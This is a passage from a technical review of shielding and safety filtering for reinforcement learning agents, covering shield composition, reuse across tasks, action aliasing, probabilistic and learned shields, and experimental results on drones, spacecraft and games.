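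In the experiment, this assumption held during training and failed during evaluation. One shield enforced both rules where it could and allowed any action where it could not. The agent with this shield had a success rate of 1.00 in training and 0.00 in evaluation. The adaptive shield detected that the assumption had failed and changed the flooding rule to require the pump to run after high water only if there was no methane. The agent with this shield scored 1.00 in both phases. The evaluation judged every method by the changed rules because no controller could have kept the original ones. Since the change was made automatically, a person who had approved the original rules would need to review them again.

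Brorholt and colleagues call two shields compatible if every state has at least one action that both allow. Engineers can then apply both. If two shields are incompatible, a single shield for both rules may still exist, but it has to intervene earlier.

Suppose a boat is drifting down a river toward a fork, with one mooring before it. One rule forbids the left channel and another forbids the right. Each rule's shield lets the boat drift past the mooring, because the other channel is still open. At the fork, the two shields have no allowed action in common. A shield computed from both rules would stop the boat at the mooring. Engineers who add a rule therefore have to solve the safety game again for the whole set, and some states that were winning for each rule alone may no longer be winning.

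Dividing one rule among several agents causes a similar difficulty. Brorholt and colleagues consider a line of cars in which each must stay less than 200 metres behind the next one without hitting it. A middle car cannot ensure this alone, because a car that is hit from behind stops and can no longer control the gap in front. A shield for the middle car exists only if we assume that the car behind will not hit it, which that car's own shield guarantees. Designers have to agree on the assumptions before they compute the shields, but the cars don't need to communicate on the road.

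### New goals and new environments

In Slutzky and colleagues' set-up, a new task changes the reward but not the environment. Real requests often change the environment too, as when a household robot starts working in another house or an assistant gains access to another program.

| What is new | Example | What changes | What designers must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fetch a cup instead of a book | The reward or instruction | Nothing |
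| Place | A house with a steep ramp | The possible outcomes of actions | The model and the winning region |
| Object | A glass table the camera system does not recognise | The facts that the sensors must detect | The labelling function and perhaps the propositions |
| Tool | A command that searches a database | The available actions | The model and the definitions of propositions about actions |

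The shield has no entry for a new tool, and the proof covers only actions whose possible outcomes are in the model. To keep the guarantee, the shield must block the tool until someone has modelled it.

A formula can be task-independent even if the shield that enforces it is not. The battery rule can stay the same in every house, but when the shield sends the robot home depends on the distances and slopes in each one.

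*Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (2025) makes more of the work reusable by computing a controller from the formula without knowing the particular environment. The controller's choices depend on conditions about how the environment will behave, called prophecies. Given a model of a specific environment, engineers check which prophecies hold in each state and choose the corresponding actions. *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (2025) describes the aim as a controller that is correct and as permissive as possible for every environment. Engineers can reuse the controller, but they still have to model and check each new environment.

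Feng and colleagues deal with environments that differ in a few unknown quantities, such as how strongly a train responds to its controls. An expert proves safety for a whole family of environments, and measurements during the run narrow down which one the train is in. New measurements can only enlarge the set of states that count as safe, so a safe state never becomes unsafe while the train is in it. The proof depends on the family being broad enough to include the train's actual environment. One version assumes that actual acceleration is a fixed linear function of the commanded acceleration, so it would not cover brakes that weaken as they heat up.

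*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports experiments in which agents earned high returns with a low rate of safety costs when the physical parameters differed from those in training. These results do not prove that an agent will always be safe, so they are weaker than the proposition's guarantee, but the method applies to environments that designers cannot model exactly in advance.

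### The case for and against separate rules

The main advantage of separate rules is that people can audit one set and reuse it for thousands of tasks. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that a shield must work for any design, so engineers can compute it without analysing the system it will control, which may be unknown or too complex. If a developer later updates the agent, the earlier audit still applies as long as the environment, sensors and available actions stay the same.

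Slutzky and colleagues' quadcopter imitated its safe teacher much less well on new targets. The winning region, however, would be the same for every target, because it depends on the forbidden cubes and the flight dynamics. Computing it could be difficult, since the quadcopter's state has twelve continuous numbers, but engineers would have to do so only once.

The main argument against relying on separate rules is that new tasks tend to bring changes that break the guarantee's premises. People want general-purpose agents partly because such agents can work in new places, handle new objects and use new tools. Auditing the formulas does not show whether the model and the labels still fit the new conditions.

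Besides the shields, Georgescu and colleagues tested two learning algorithms that build the safety constraint into training. In Seaquest, after the oxygen began to fall faster, both still had a success rate of 1.00, while the fixed shield's rate was 0.00. They achieved this by acting very cautiously, and their average rewards were only about 20 and 22, compared with 59 for the adaptive shield. In the mine, however, both algorithms' success rates fell from 1.00 in training to 0.01 in evaluation.

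The case for separation is stronger for some rules than for others. The account rule carries over to new environments as long as the labels are correct and every way of reading an account passes through the shield, because an assistant can always decline to read an account. Rules about batteries, oxygen or braking distances also need a correct model of the physical environment, which engineers have to recheck whenever the environment changes.

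## What shielding does to reinforcement learning

A shield's guarantee holds for any policy, so it also covers training, when an agent tries actions it knows little about. But a shield changes what the agent experiences, so it can change what the agent learns.

Many recent experiments use safety filters instead of shields. A safety filter also corrects actions that could lead to a violation, but engineers usually compute it without an automaton, for continuous quantities such as position and speed. Its rules are mostly limits on the current state, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. Results with filters therefore provide evidence about how agents learn when their actions are corrected, but little evidence about rules that depend on the past.

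### Before the learner or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield in the training loop. A preemptive shield comes before the learner and gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from at each step. A post-posed shield comes after the learner, where it checks the action the agent proposes and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe.

With a preemptive shield, the agent in effect learns in a smaller MDP without the unsafe actions. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does this with a mask, a list of yes-or-no values, one for each action. The learning algorithm has to accept a set of actions that changes from step to step. A post-posed shield doesn't have this requirement, and it works even with an agent that has finished training, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

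A post-posed shield must also select a safe action to substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe one and picks an action from outside the list only if every listed action is unsafe.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of restricting an agent to safe actions: masking, replacement by a random safe action or a fixed fallback, and projection, which picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for choices such as "open the account" or "send the email". They tested the methods with five learning algorithms on balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor. All three kept the agent safe, and replacement performed best on average. A fallback can still be a poor choice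 for the task, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a post-posed shield may force the agent into safe but inferior behaviour in dangerous situations.

### Which action gets the reward

When the shield replaces an action, the agent has two actions to learn from but only one reward. Suppose the corridor robot, with one unit of spare charge, proposes to move away from its dock, and the shield sends it home instead. The reward that follows results from moving home, so the agent credits it to that action. Alshiekh and colleagues offer two ways to treat the rejected proposal. The agent can assign it a penalty, and so learn to avoid it without ever running the battery flat, or it can give it the same reward as moving home. The shield has to stay on in both cases, because even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy makes no unsafe proposals.

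When a safety filter replaces an agent's proposed action, the type of learning algorithm limits which action can be recorded for training. On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's own choices. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) that such an algorithm must therefore record the proposed action with the result of the executed one. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, so they can record the executed action and treat the filter as an expert.

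*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "action aliasing" for the problem created by giving a rejected proposal the same reward as its replacement. For example, if a filter caps a vehicle's speed at 10 metres per second, proposals of 11 and 30 both become 10 and earn the same reward. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the estimated reward, which is flat between 11 and 30. If the best speed is 8, a policy that proposes 30 may therefore never find it.

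A penalty proportional to the squared correction restores the slope. With a limit of 10 and a weight of *w*, the penalty is *w* for a proposal of 11 and 400*w* for a proposal of 30, so training moves the policy's proposals back toward the limit. Designers can also build the correction into the policy and differentiate through it, but the derivative is zero in the same direction. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm in this second design, but that with suitable remedies it could match or beat the first.

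Evidence on penalties for corrected actions is mixed. They improved training in the experiments of Krasowski and colleagues. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that an optimal policy would never propose an action that needs correcting, so in principle penalties should not lower the best achievable reward. But in their drone experiment, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 lowered the average return from 214.1 to 202.4, out of a possible 250. This is probably because a policy with some randomness triggers corrections by accident near the limits, so with a heavy penalty it learns to stay well away from them.

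### When learning still converges

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any standard MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues show that, under two conditions, these proofs still apply when the agent is shielded, because the original MDP and the shield together form another MDP.

First, the learner must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water-tank example, the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. An agent that sees only the water level can't tell whether "open" will open the valve or do nothing, so it also needs to know how long ago the valve last moved. The battery rule doesn't require this extra information, because the robot's position and charge already determine which actions the shield allows.

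The second condition is that the way a post-posed shield picks a substitute action must not change over time. The shield may choose at random, but the probabilities must be fixed for each combination of environment state, shield state and proposal.

Convergence alone does not guarantee a good policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an optimal policy learned with a perfect filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the rule, provided the filter is still in place when the policy is used. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe, which corresponds to the winning region.

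The filter lets only safe actions through, so no policy can get a higher return behind it than the best safe policy does. A perfect filter leaves the best safe policy's actions unchanged, because they are all safe, so that policy keeps its full return. If the filter also blocks some safe actions, this is no longer guaranteed, and the agent may lose reward. The theorem also assumes that every training run starts in a safe state, that the environment and the reward stay the same, and that rewards are bounded.

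Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks: reaching a goal while avoiding pillars and a surrounding wall, and driving fast around a circle inside a wall. Their filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and it allowed no violations in five training runs of each task. Final returns matched or exceeded those of two learning methods without a filter. The agent also learned considerably faster on the circle task, probably because the reward for speed would otherwise have led it to hit the wall. The effect was smaller on the goal task, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles.

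In practice, an agent may finish training far from the optimum. Markgraf and colleagues note that learning rarely finds optimal policies when states and actions are continuous, so the theorem implies little about the outcome of a training run of limited length.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of environment, one of them in two versions. Each shield took about two seconds or less to compute.

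| Environment and task | Rule enforced | Result with the shield | Result without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid: a robot visits coloured regions in order | No crashes; no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | No negative rewards; faster learning | Negative rewards; with large penalties for unsafe actions, the agent never reached the top score |
| 15 × 9 grid: the same kind of task, with a moving opponent | No crashes into walls or the opponent | No negative rewards; one version found the best path | Negative rewards; the agent did not find the best path |
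| Self-driving car: circle a block clockwise | No crashes into walls | No crashes; faster learning | Rewards rose, but crashes continued to the end |
| *Seaquest*: score points with a submarine | Surface before oxygen runs out; do not surface early without divers | No violations; similar score | Similar score |
| Water tank: use little energy | Never overflow or run dry; keep each valve setting for three seconds | Best policy found much sooner | Best policy found eventually |

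The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every environment, and in most they learned faster. Part of the speed-up in the grids came from the ranked lists of actions, because the agent could update its estimate for each action the shield rejected at a step. In the larger grid, only an agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties for rejected ones found the best path. Shielded agents with penalties or a single proposal settled on worse paths.

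The tests were small and used favourable models. The shields for the two grids were built from exact descriptions of the environment, and the *Seaquest* shield read oxygen and depth directly from the simulator, while the learner received only the screen image. Alshiekh and colleagues present the learning results as reward curves, with few exact figures.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect on training more precisely, using a filter for a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. They corrected unsafe actions, penalised corrections and started each training run from a state in which the filter could find a safe continuation. These changes cut the share of training steps that broke the limits on position, speed or angle from 82.8% to 0.22%. Some violations remained because they had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. The drone reached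 80% of its final return in about a tenth as many training steps as with standard training, but each step took about five times as long to compute.

An agent trained in simulation with the filter on had an average return of 316.1 out of 375 on a real drone, compared with 263.5 for one trained without the filter. The filter was on in every test flight. The agent trained without the filter kept pushing against the limits, and the filter kept stopping it, which made its flight jerky.

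### A spacecraft trained with and without a shield

Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, kept the task and the safety rules in separate LTL formulas. Their simulated spacecraft photographs targets on Earth. Every three minutes the agent chooses to charge the battery, slow the reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn the spacecraft) or take pictures in one of two imaging modes. The safety specification is

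G ¬(*lowcharge* ∨ *fastwheels*),

where *lowcharge* means less than 20% charge and *fastwheels* means a wheel speed above 80% of the maximum. The main task is to take five acceptable images, alternating between modes A and B:

F(*a* ∧ XF(*b* ∧ XF(*a* ∧ XF(*b* ∧ XF *a*)))).

Reed and colleagues translated the formulas into an automaton and derived the reward from it. The agent earns a reward when the automaton moves forward, for example after an acceptable image. If the reward includes the safety specification, the agent loses one point for breaking a rule and the training run ends.

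They built the shield from a model with 100 states, describing only rotation rate, wheel speed and battery charge. A classical shield, which allows no risk at all, found no safe action in this model. They therefore tried three shields that each estimated the risk of a violation differently and blocked an action if that risk was 5% or more. The shields replaced blocked actions without any penalty.

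The results below are for the simplest of the three shields, which looks one step ahead. Each row summarises 1,000 simulated runs of 90 actions. The last column gives the average number of replaced actions in runs that completed the task.

| Formulas in the reward | Shield in training | Shield in use | Task completed | Rule broken | Spacecraft failed | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
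| Task | No | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% | – |
| Task and safety | No | No | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% | – |
| Task | No | Yes | 79.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 13.6 |
| Task and safety | No | Yes | 85.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 3.7 |
| Task | Yes | Yes | 64.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 44.0 |
| Task and safety | Yes | Yes | 74.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 48.6 |

The other two shields gave similar results. Across all three, between 0.2% and 1.2% of runs broke a rule, and no spacecraft failed.

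The table doesn't show how many runs both completed the task and broke a rule, so it only puts bounds on the safe completion rate, the share of runs that complete the task without breaking a rule. For the agent whose reward covered only the task, this rate was at most 44.7% without a shield and at least 78.8% with one. For the agent whose reward also included the safety rules, it was between 79.2% and 88.3% without a shield and between 85.3% and 85.9% with one. The shield made this second agent safer, but it may not have increased its safe completion rate.

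The agents trained with the shield did worst at the task, and the shield replaced about half of their actions. The shield's restrictions alone do not explain these results, because an agent trained without the shield completed 85.9% of tasks when the same shield was applied. Reed and colleagues conclude that the agents trained with the shield learned to rely on its interventions. Action aliasing is a plausible cause, since these agents received no penalty for proposing actions that the shield rejected.

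The best combination was to train on both formulas without a shield and then add the shield. This is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real spacecraft the violations during training could destroy the vehicle.

### Removing the shield after training

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained their simulated drone with its filter and then tested it without the filter, a test that Reed and colleagues did not run with their shield. The limits on the drone's position were 5% narrower than the figure of eight it was meant to follow, so it could not follow the path exactly without breaking them.

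| Penalty weight in training | Return with the filter | Return after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Once the filter was removed, the drone could hardly do its task with a light penalty but flew as well as before with a heavy one. Heavier penalties also reduced violations of the limits but did not eliminate them, so a good return after the filter is removed does not show that the agent has become safe.

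Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, wanted to remove the filter from teams of robots because it requires every robot's position and planned action. Its computing time also grew from 0.3 milliseconds for three robots to 16.9 for twenty. They first trained three simulated robots behind the filter with a standard algorithm. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of test runs, although all of them reached their goals.

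They identify two causes. One is action aliasing, which makes unsafe proposals look as good as the safe actions that replaced them, so they used an algorithm that learns only from executed actions. The other is that the filter keeps robots out of near-collisions, so the training data do not show how to get out of one. To fill this gap, they generated artificial near-collision states, ran the filter on each and trained the policy to copy the filter's actions.

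| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| Learning from executed actions and copying the filter | 0.0% | 7.0% |

The percentages are shares of test runs without a filter. With robots that sensed only their surroundings, the full method produced no collisions in 1,800 runs under training settings, and it worked in 17 of 18 flights with small real drones. Training involved at most three robots, and the safety that the policy had learned carried over only in part to the test with 16.

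Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability of a collision for robots that control their velocity directly. The bound assumes that the training states adequately cover the states the robots will meet in use. A new task can break this assumption by leading robots into states that training did not cover.

### Changing the task

Few experiments directly test one shield on several tasks that the agent never saw in training. Oh and colleagues state that one filter can serve any number of tasks that share an environment and a set of forbidden states. Their two tasks don't test this, because pillars were forbidden in one and absent from the other.

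The spacecraft study comes closer. Reed and colleagues used the same safety specification for a simple imaging task and a five-image task, but they tested the shields only on the five-image task. The violation rate stayed low as the orbits and targets varied at random. This is evidence that a shield can work with new targets, but not evidence that it can work with a new kind of instruction. Feng and colleagues varied the physics of the environment rather than the task.

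A direct test would keep the rules, environment and shield fixed, train an agent on some instructions and then give it others. If the shield's assumptions hold, the proof guarantees that the agent will break no rule, but how much it would still accomplish is an open question. Slutzky and colleagues found that agents imitating a safe teacher departed much further from the teacher on new tasks. Such an agent might propose unsafe actions more often when the instruction is unfamiliar, so the shield would intervene more and the agent would complete fewer tasks. The number of interventions and the safe completion rate on new tasks would therefore be more informative than the violation rate alone.

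### The price of caution

A shield can reduce an agent's reward because the rule forbids behaviour that earns reward, because the shield blocks safe actions, or because the agent learns poorly with the shield in place. Experiments rarely separate these causes. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added the filter to a drone that had trained without one, its return fell from 222.1 to 200.2, or about 10%. But the unfiltered drone had earned part of its return by flying outside the limits, so some of that drop is due to the rule itself.

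The spacecraft is the clearest example of excessive caution. The classical shield would have left the agent with no permitted action, while shields that tolerated a small estimated risk let it complete most tasks. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* describes classical shields as overly conservative when the specification accepts a small probability of violation. Even the more tolerant shields were probably stricter than necessary, since their violation rates of 0.2% to 1.2% were well below the 5% threshold. Reed and colleagues attribute this to their coarse model, which includes the speed of the wheels' spin but not its direction, so the shield must allow for the worst case.

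The loss also depends on the task. If no passer-by ever appears, the corridor shield that accounts for one doesn't reduce the robot's reward on errands to the first two cells, but it prevents the robot from earning any reward on errands to cell 3. Average reward on familiar errands could therefore show no loss, even if the shield makes the next request impossible.

The method in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* learns its model from data, so the loss can shrink during training. As the model improves, the shield becomes less restrictive and the agent's reward can approach the optimum.

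## Shields when the model is uncertain or must be learned

A classical shield allows only actions that are safe under every outcome the model permits. In some environments, no useful action meets this requirement. In others, engineers have no model to start from. They can accept a small probability of violation, learn the model from experience, or do both, but in each case they lose the guarantee that the agent never breaks the rule.

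### Measuring the risk of each action

Suppose a passer-by has an independent 1% chance of obstructing each of the corridor robot's moves. A classical shield would still keep the robot on its dock, even though a long series of obstructions is very unlikely.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, rate each action by the probability of a later violation, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

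risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *m*(*s′*),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*, and *m*(*s′*) is the lowest probability of violation that any policy can achieve from *s′*. Standard algorithms for analysing MDPs compute these values. For the corridor robot, two states give the following risks.

| State | Move home | Stay | Move out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, charge 4 | 0.0004% | 0.03% | 2.94% |
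| Cell 3, charge 3 | 2.97% | 100% | 100% |

A robot that heads home from cell 2 runs out of charge only if passers-by obstruct at least three of its next four moves. In cell 3 with charge 3, it needs three clear moves in a row. With a 1% chance of obstruction on each move, its chance of running out of charge is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%.

A shield with an absolute threshold λ allows every action whose risk is at most λ. Jansen and colleagues mainly use a relative threshold δ between 0 and 1, which allows an action if δ · risk(*s*, *a*) is at most the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, for example, an allowed action can be at most twice as risky as the safest one.

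| Threshold | Allowed in cell 2, charge 4 | Allowed in cell 3, charge 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, λ = 5% | home, stay, out | home |
| Absolute, λ = 1% | home, stay | none |
| Relative, δ = 0.5 | home | home |
| Relative, δ = 0.01 | home, stay | home, stay, out |

An absolute threshold can leave the agent with no allowed action. A relative threshold always allows the safest action, but a lenient one can also allow very risky actions in a dangerous state. For example, with δ = 0.01, the robot in cell 3 is allowed to wait until it is certain to run flat. If the safest action carries no risk, a relative threshold above zero blocks every action that carries any risk.

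Jansen and colleagues tested a relative shield on the video game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots while ghosts chase it. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, because over unlimited time the probability of a violation is often 1 and errors in the model accumulate. With one ghost in a small maze, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts in a larger maze, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without it. With four ghosts, the shield raised the agent's average score from −129 to 340, but the agent still never won, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep it from being surrounded.

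### How small risks add up

Even if a shield limits the risk of each action, the risk accumulates over a run. If each of 100 steps carries an independent 1% risk of a violation, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total at 5%, the risk per step could be only about 0.05%. The same arithmetic applies to 100 tasks with a 1% risk each.

A threshold shield allows this accumulation because it evaluates each step as if the agent will be as careful as possible from then on, and it keeps no record of the risks already taken. With a 5% threshold, the corridor robot may visit cell 3 on every trip, at a risk of about 3% each time. After 24 such trips, it is more likely than not to have run flat.

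Looking only a limited number of steps ahead can also hide risk. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) built shields that normally allow an action only if the agent can then stay safe for the next *h* steps with an estimated probability of at least 95%. In one simulation, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. The trained agent took the dangerous road when *h* was 75 or less, with a 40.1% chance of a violation, but took the safe road when *h* was 100 or more.

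In another simulation, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could pull it in. Raising *h* from 6 to 200 cut the chance of a violation from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the agent's reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

### Bounding the risk of a whole run

Designers want a shield that keeps the total risk of a run below a chosen limit and never interferes with a policy that already respects that limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

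Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two bridges, and crossing either bridge is certain to break a rule. The designers accept at most a 50% chance of a violation. A policy that crosses only the left bridge or only the right bridge stays within this limit, but a policy that crosses whichever bridge it reaches always breaks the rule. At the left bridge, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done at the right one. Allowing both crossings therefore permits the policy that always breaks the rule, while blocking either crossing interferes with an acceptable policy.

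An "optimistic" shield adds up the extra risk taken during a run and permits only the safest actions once this total would exceed the budget. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but it cannot guarantee that risk stays within the limit, because it assumes that the agent would have been careful if chance events had gone differently. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the opposite. It guarantees the limit, but in experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield.

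A more useful design starts with a classical shield, then permits risky choices from the agent's recorded runs one at a time. It keeps each addition only if the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. Engineers can extend the shield this way while the agent is in use, but only between runs, because updates during a run can void the guarantee.

In a simulated power-management problem with a 1% limit on the probability of a safety violation, an agent that ignored safety had a probability of 47.9%. A shield that checked each action separately left this figure unchanged, while one built up between runs reduced it to about 1%. In a drone-delivery problem with a 20% limit, the equivalent shield kept the probability at about 16% and allowed 53.8% of the agent's choices, compared with 20.7% for a classical shield.

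This guarantee also holds on new tasks, but the shield uses its risk budget on the choices it encounters first. A new task might require different risky choices, and the shield might have to block them because familiar tasks have already used up the budget.

### Learning the probabilities of known outcomes

Engineers often know what can happen after an action but not how likely each outcome is. Brorholt and colleagues give their algorithm a graph of the possible transitions and a set of safe states. As the agent trains, the algorithm counts the outcomes of each action and estimates a range for each probability. It computes the "robust" shield from the worst values in these ranges and the "optimistic" shield from the best. By default, the algorithm recomputes the shield every 1,000 training runs.

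The robust version starts out cautious because it takes many safe tries to rule out a high accident rate. If an action has gone well in all of 20 independent tries, a true accident rate of 14% is still consistent with the data at the 95% confidence level. The upper limit falls below 5% only after 59 tries without an accident. If the shield blocks the action until then, the agent can never collect the evidence that would clear it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose at random among all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of its training steps. This helps it find better routes but leaves those steps unprotected.

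In most of the five environments, the learned shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. In the gravity simulation, the final policy had a 3.9% chance of a violation with the learned shield and 99.2% with no shield. With the shield computed from the true probabilities, the chance was similar, at 4.5%, but the policy earned more than twice the reward.

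The learned shield did worse in a simulation of two aircraft on crossing paths, where the final chance of a violation was 8.3%. The other aircraft moved at random, so its behaviour took more data to learn. Much of the time, the shield found no action that met the 5% threshold, so it fell back on the actions closest to the safest one.

One estimation method produces ranges that contain all the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. The default method is guaranteed to reach the true values only with unlimited data. Neither method lets the shield bound the total risk of a run, because the shield still evaluates each state separately.

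### Inferring an automaton from experience

Waga and colleagues assume less prior knowledge. Their "dynamic shielding" starts with only a safety specification and records the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The algorithm arranges the recorded runs in a tree, then merges points after which the environment appears to behave the same way. The resulting finite automaton serves as the model in an ordinary safety game. The algorithm regularly rebuilds the automaton and the shield during training.

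Merging lets the shield anticipate dangers the agent has not met. If two positions have led to the same results so far and an action caused a crash at one of them, the shield can block that action at both. With little data, however, the algorithm might merge positions that really differ, so Waga and colleagues require a long enough matching sequence before each merge. They also treat untried actions as safe, because otherwise the shield would stop the agent from exploring.

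The guarantee holds only once the automaton correctly represents the real system. This happens in the limit if the agent eventually explores every available action and its runs are long enough to reach every state. The method also assumes that the same actions by the agent and the environment always have the same result.

Before that point, the agent still breaks rules. In a car-racing simulation, dynamic shielding led to about 77% fewer training runs with undesired behaviour than ordinary training. In a grid with another robot moving at random, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The final controllers for the grid were also slightly less safe with the shield, avoiding undesired behaviour in 73% of test runs compared with 80% without it. In a taxi simulation, the final controllers avoided undesired behaviour in 100% of test runs with the shield and 57% without it.

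### Learning continuous dynamics with error bounds

For systems such as spacecraft, Reed and Lahijanian learn the shield's model from samples that each record a state, an action and the next state. Their statistical model predicts the next state and gives an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. The bound holds only if random disturbances are limited in size and the dynamics meet a precise smoothness condition, with a known limit on their complexity.

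The algorithm divides the continuous state space into cells. For each action and pair of cells, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of moving from one cell to the other. These bounds allow for prediction errors, random disturbances and differences between points in the same cell. The algorithm combines the cells with the automaton for the safety rule and deletes actions whose worst-case probability of violation reaches a limit, such as 5%. Each deletion changes the risk elsewhere, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until nothing changes.

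This calculation assumes that the agent will later make the most dangerous choices the shield still allows. The total risk from any state the algorithm certifies therefore stays below the limit under every permitted policy. The assumption also makes the shield stricter. In the example with two bridges, it would block both crossings.

In tests on a system with two state variables, the shielded agent broke no rules in a million simulated runs of 1,000 steps. For a spacecraft with six variables, building the model took 17 hours and 125,000 samples for each mode of operation. A shield that required the craft to stay safe for the next two steps kept all 1,000 simulated spacecraft working for ten orbits under a policy that chose actions at random, whereas every craft without the shield failed. Under the stricter rule "always stay safe", the algorithm found no safe action.

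These results do not account for collecting the samples, which for the spacecraft came from a simulator. A real spacecraft would have to collect them before it had a shield.

### Looking ahead in a learned simulation

Dividing the state space into cells is impractical when the agent observes its environment through images. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) instead train a neural network, called a world model, to predict how the environment will respond to actions. Designers supply labels that mark unsafe states. Before the agent acts, the shield simulates many possible futures under the agent's current policy and calculates the share that stay safe for the next *n* steps. If that share is too low, a backup policy trained to avoid violations takes over. Another network estimates the risk beyond the end of each simulation.

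To estimate the probability of staying safe to within ε, with confidence 1 − *d*, the shield needs

*m* ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/*d*)

simulated futures. For an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 2,952. The theorem also requires the model's one-step predictions to be accurate to within ε/*n* in every state. Looking 20 steps ahead, the model may misjudge the probability of any set of next states by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

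Goodall and Belardinelli also give a number of observations that is enough to guarantee this accuracy when the algorithm simply counts outcomes. For an environment the size of the corridor, with 35 states and three actions, their formula gives about 1.6 billion tries of each likely action in a given state. Learning may need far fewer in practice, but the formal guarantee is of little use early in training.

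Even an accurate estimate describes only what the current policy would do, so it doesn't guarantee that the backup policy can escape once the shield detects danger. On a small set of Atari games, the method led to substantially fewer violations during training than other safety-aware learning methods, but it did not eliminate them.

### Running the shield only where it is needed

Checking every action takes time, which matters on a robot with a small computer. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce this time by proving in advance that the policy acts safely on part of its input space. The shield then runs only on the remaining inputs.

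The algorithm first splits the input space into regions and uses random sampling to find those in which the policy appears safe. A verification program then tries to prove that the policy is safe on every input in each of these regions. If it finds a counterexample, the algorithm classifies the region as unsafe. Finally, the algorithm groups the unsafe regions into larger blocks so the robot can quickly check whether its current input is in one. A block may include some safe inputs, which makes the shield run more often than necessary but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

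Corsi and colleagues tested five trained policies on each of two navigation tasks. In the simpler task, Particle World, none of the policies collided in 100 trials, yet verification found unsafe inputs for all of them. The table gives the range across the five policies for each task, with computing times shown as multiples of the time without a shield.

| | Particle World | Navigation without a map |
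|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the shield ran | 28.6–44.5% | 1.3–61.7% |
| Computing time, shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Computing time, guided by verification | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Time saved | 40.7–64.8% | 20.5–71.1% |

Verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours for each Particle World policy. Corsi and colleagues skipped it for the other task, so the savings there are based on sampling and have only a statistical guarantee.

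The map of safe regions applies to only one policy, unlike an ordinary shield. If the policy's input includes the target position, the proof can cover new targets within the verified range. If developers retrain the network for another kind of task, they have to verify it again or run the shield all the time.

### Hidden state and several agents

So far, the current state has been known. When it isn't, a strict guarantee requires the shield to allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the agent's observations. For example, a corridor robot whose battery gauge may be wrong by one unit must keep an extra unit in reserve.

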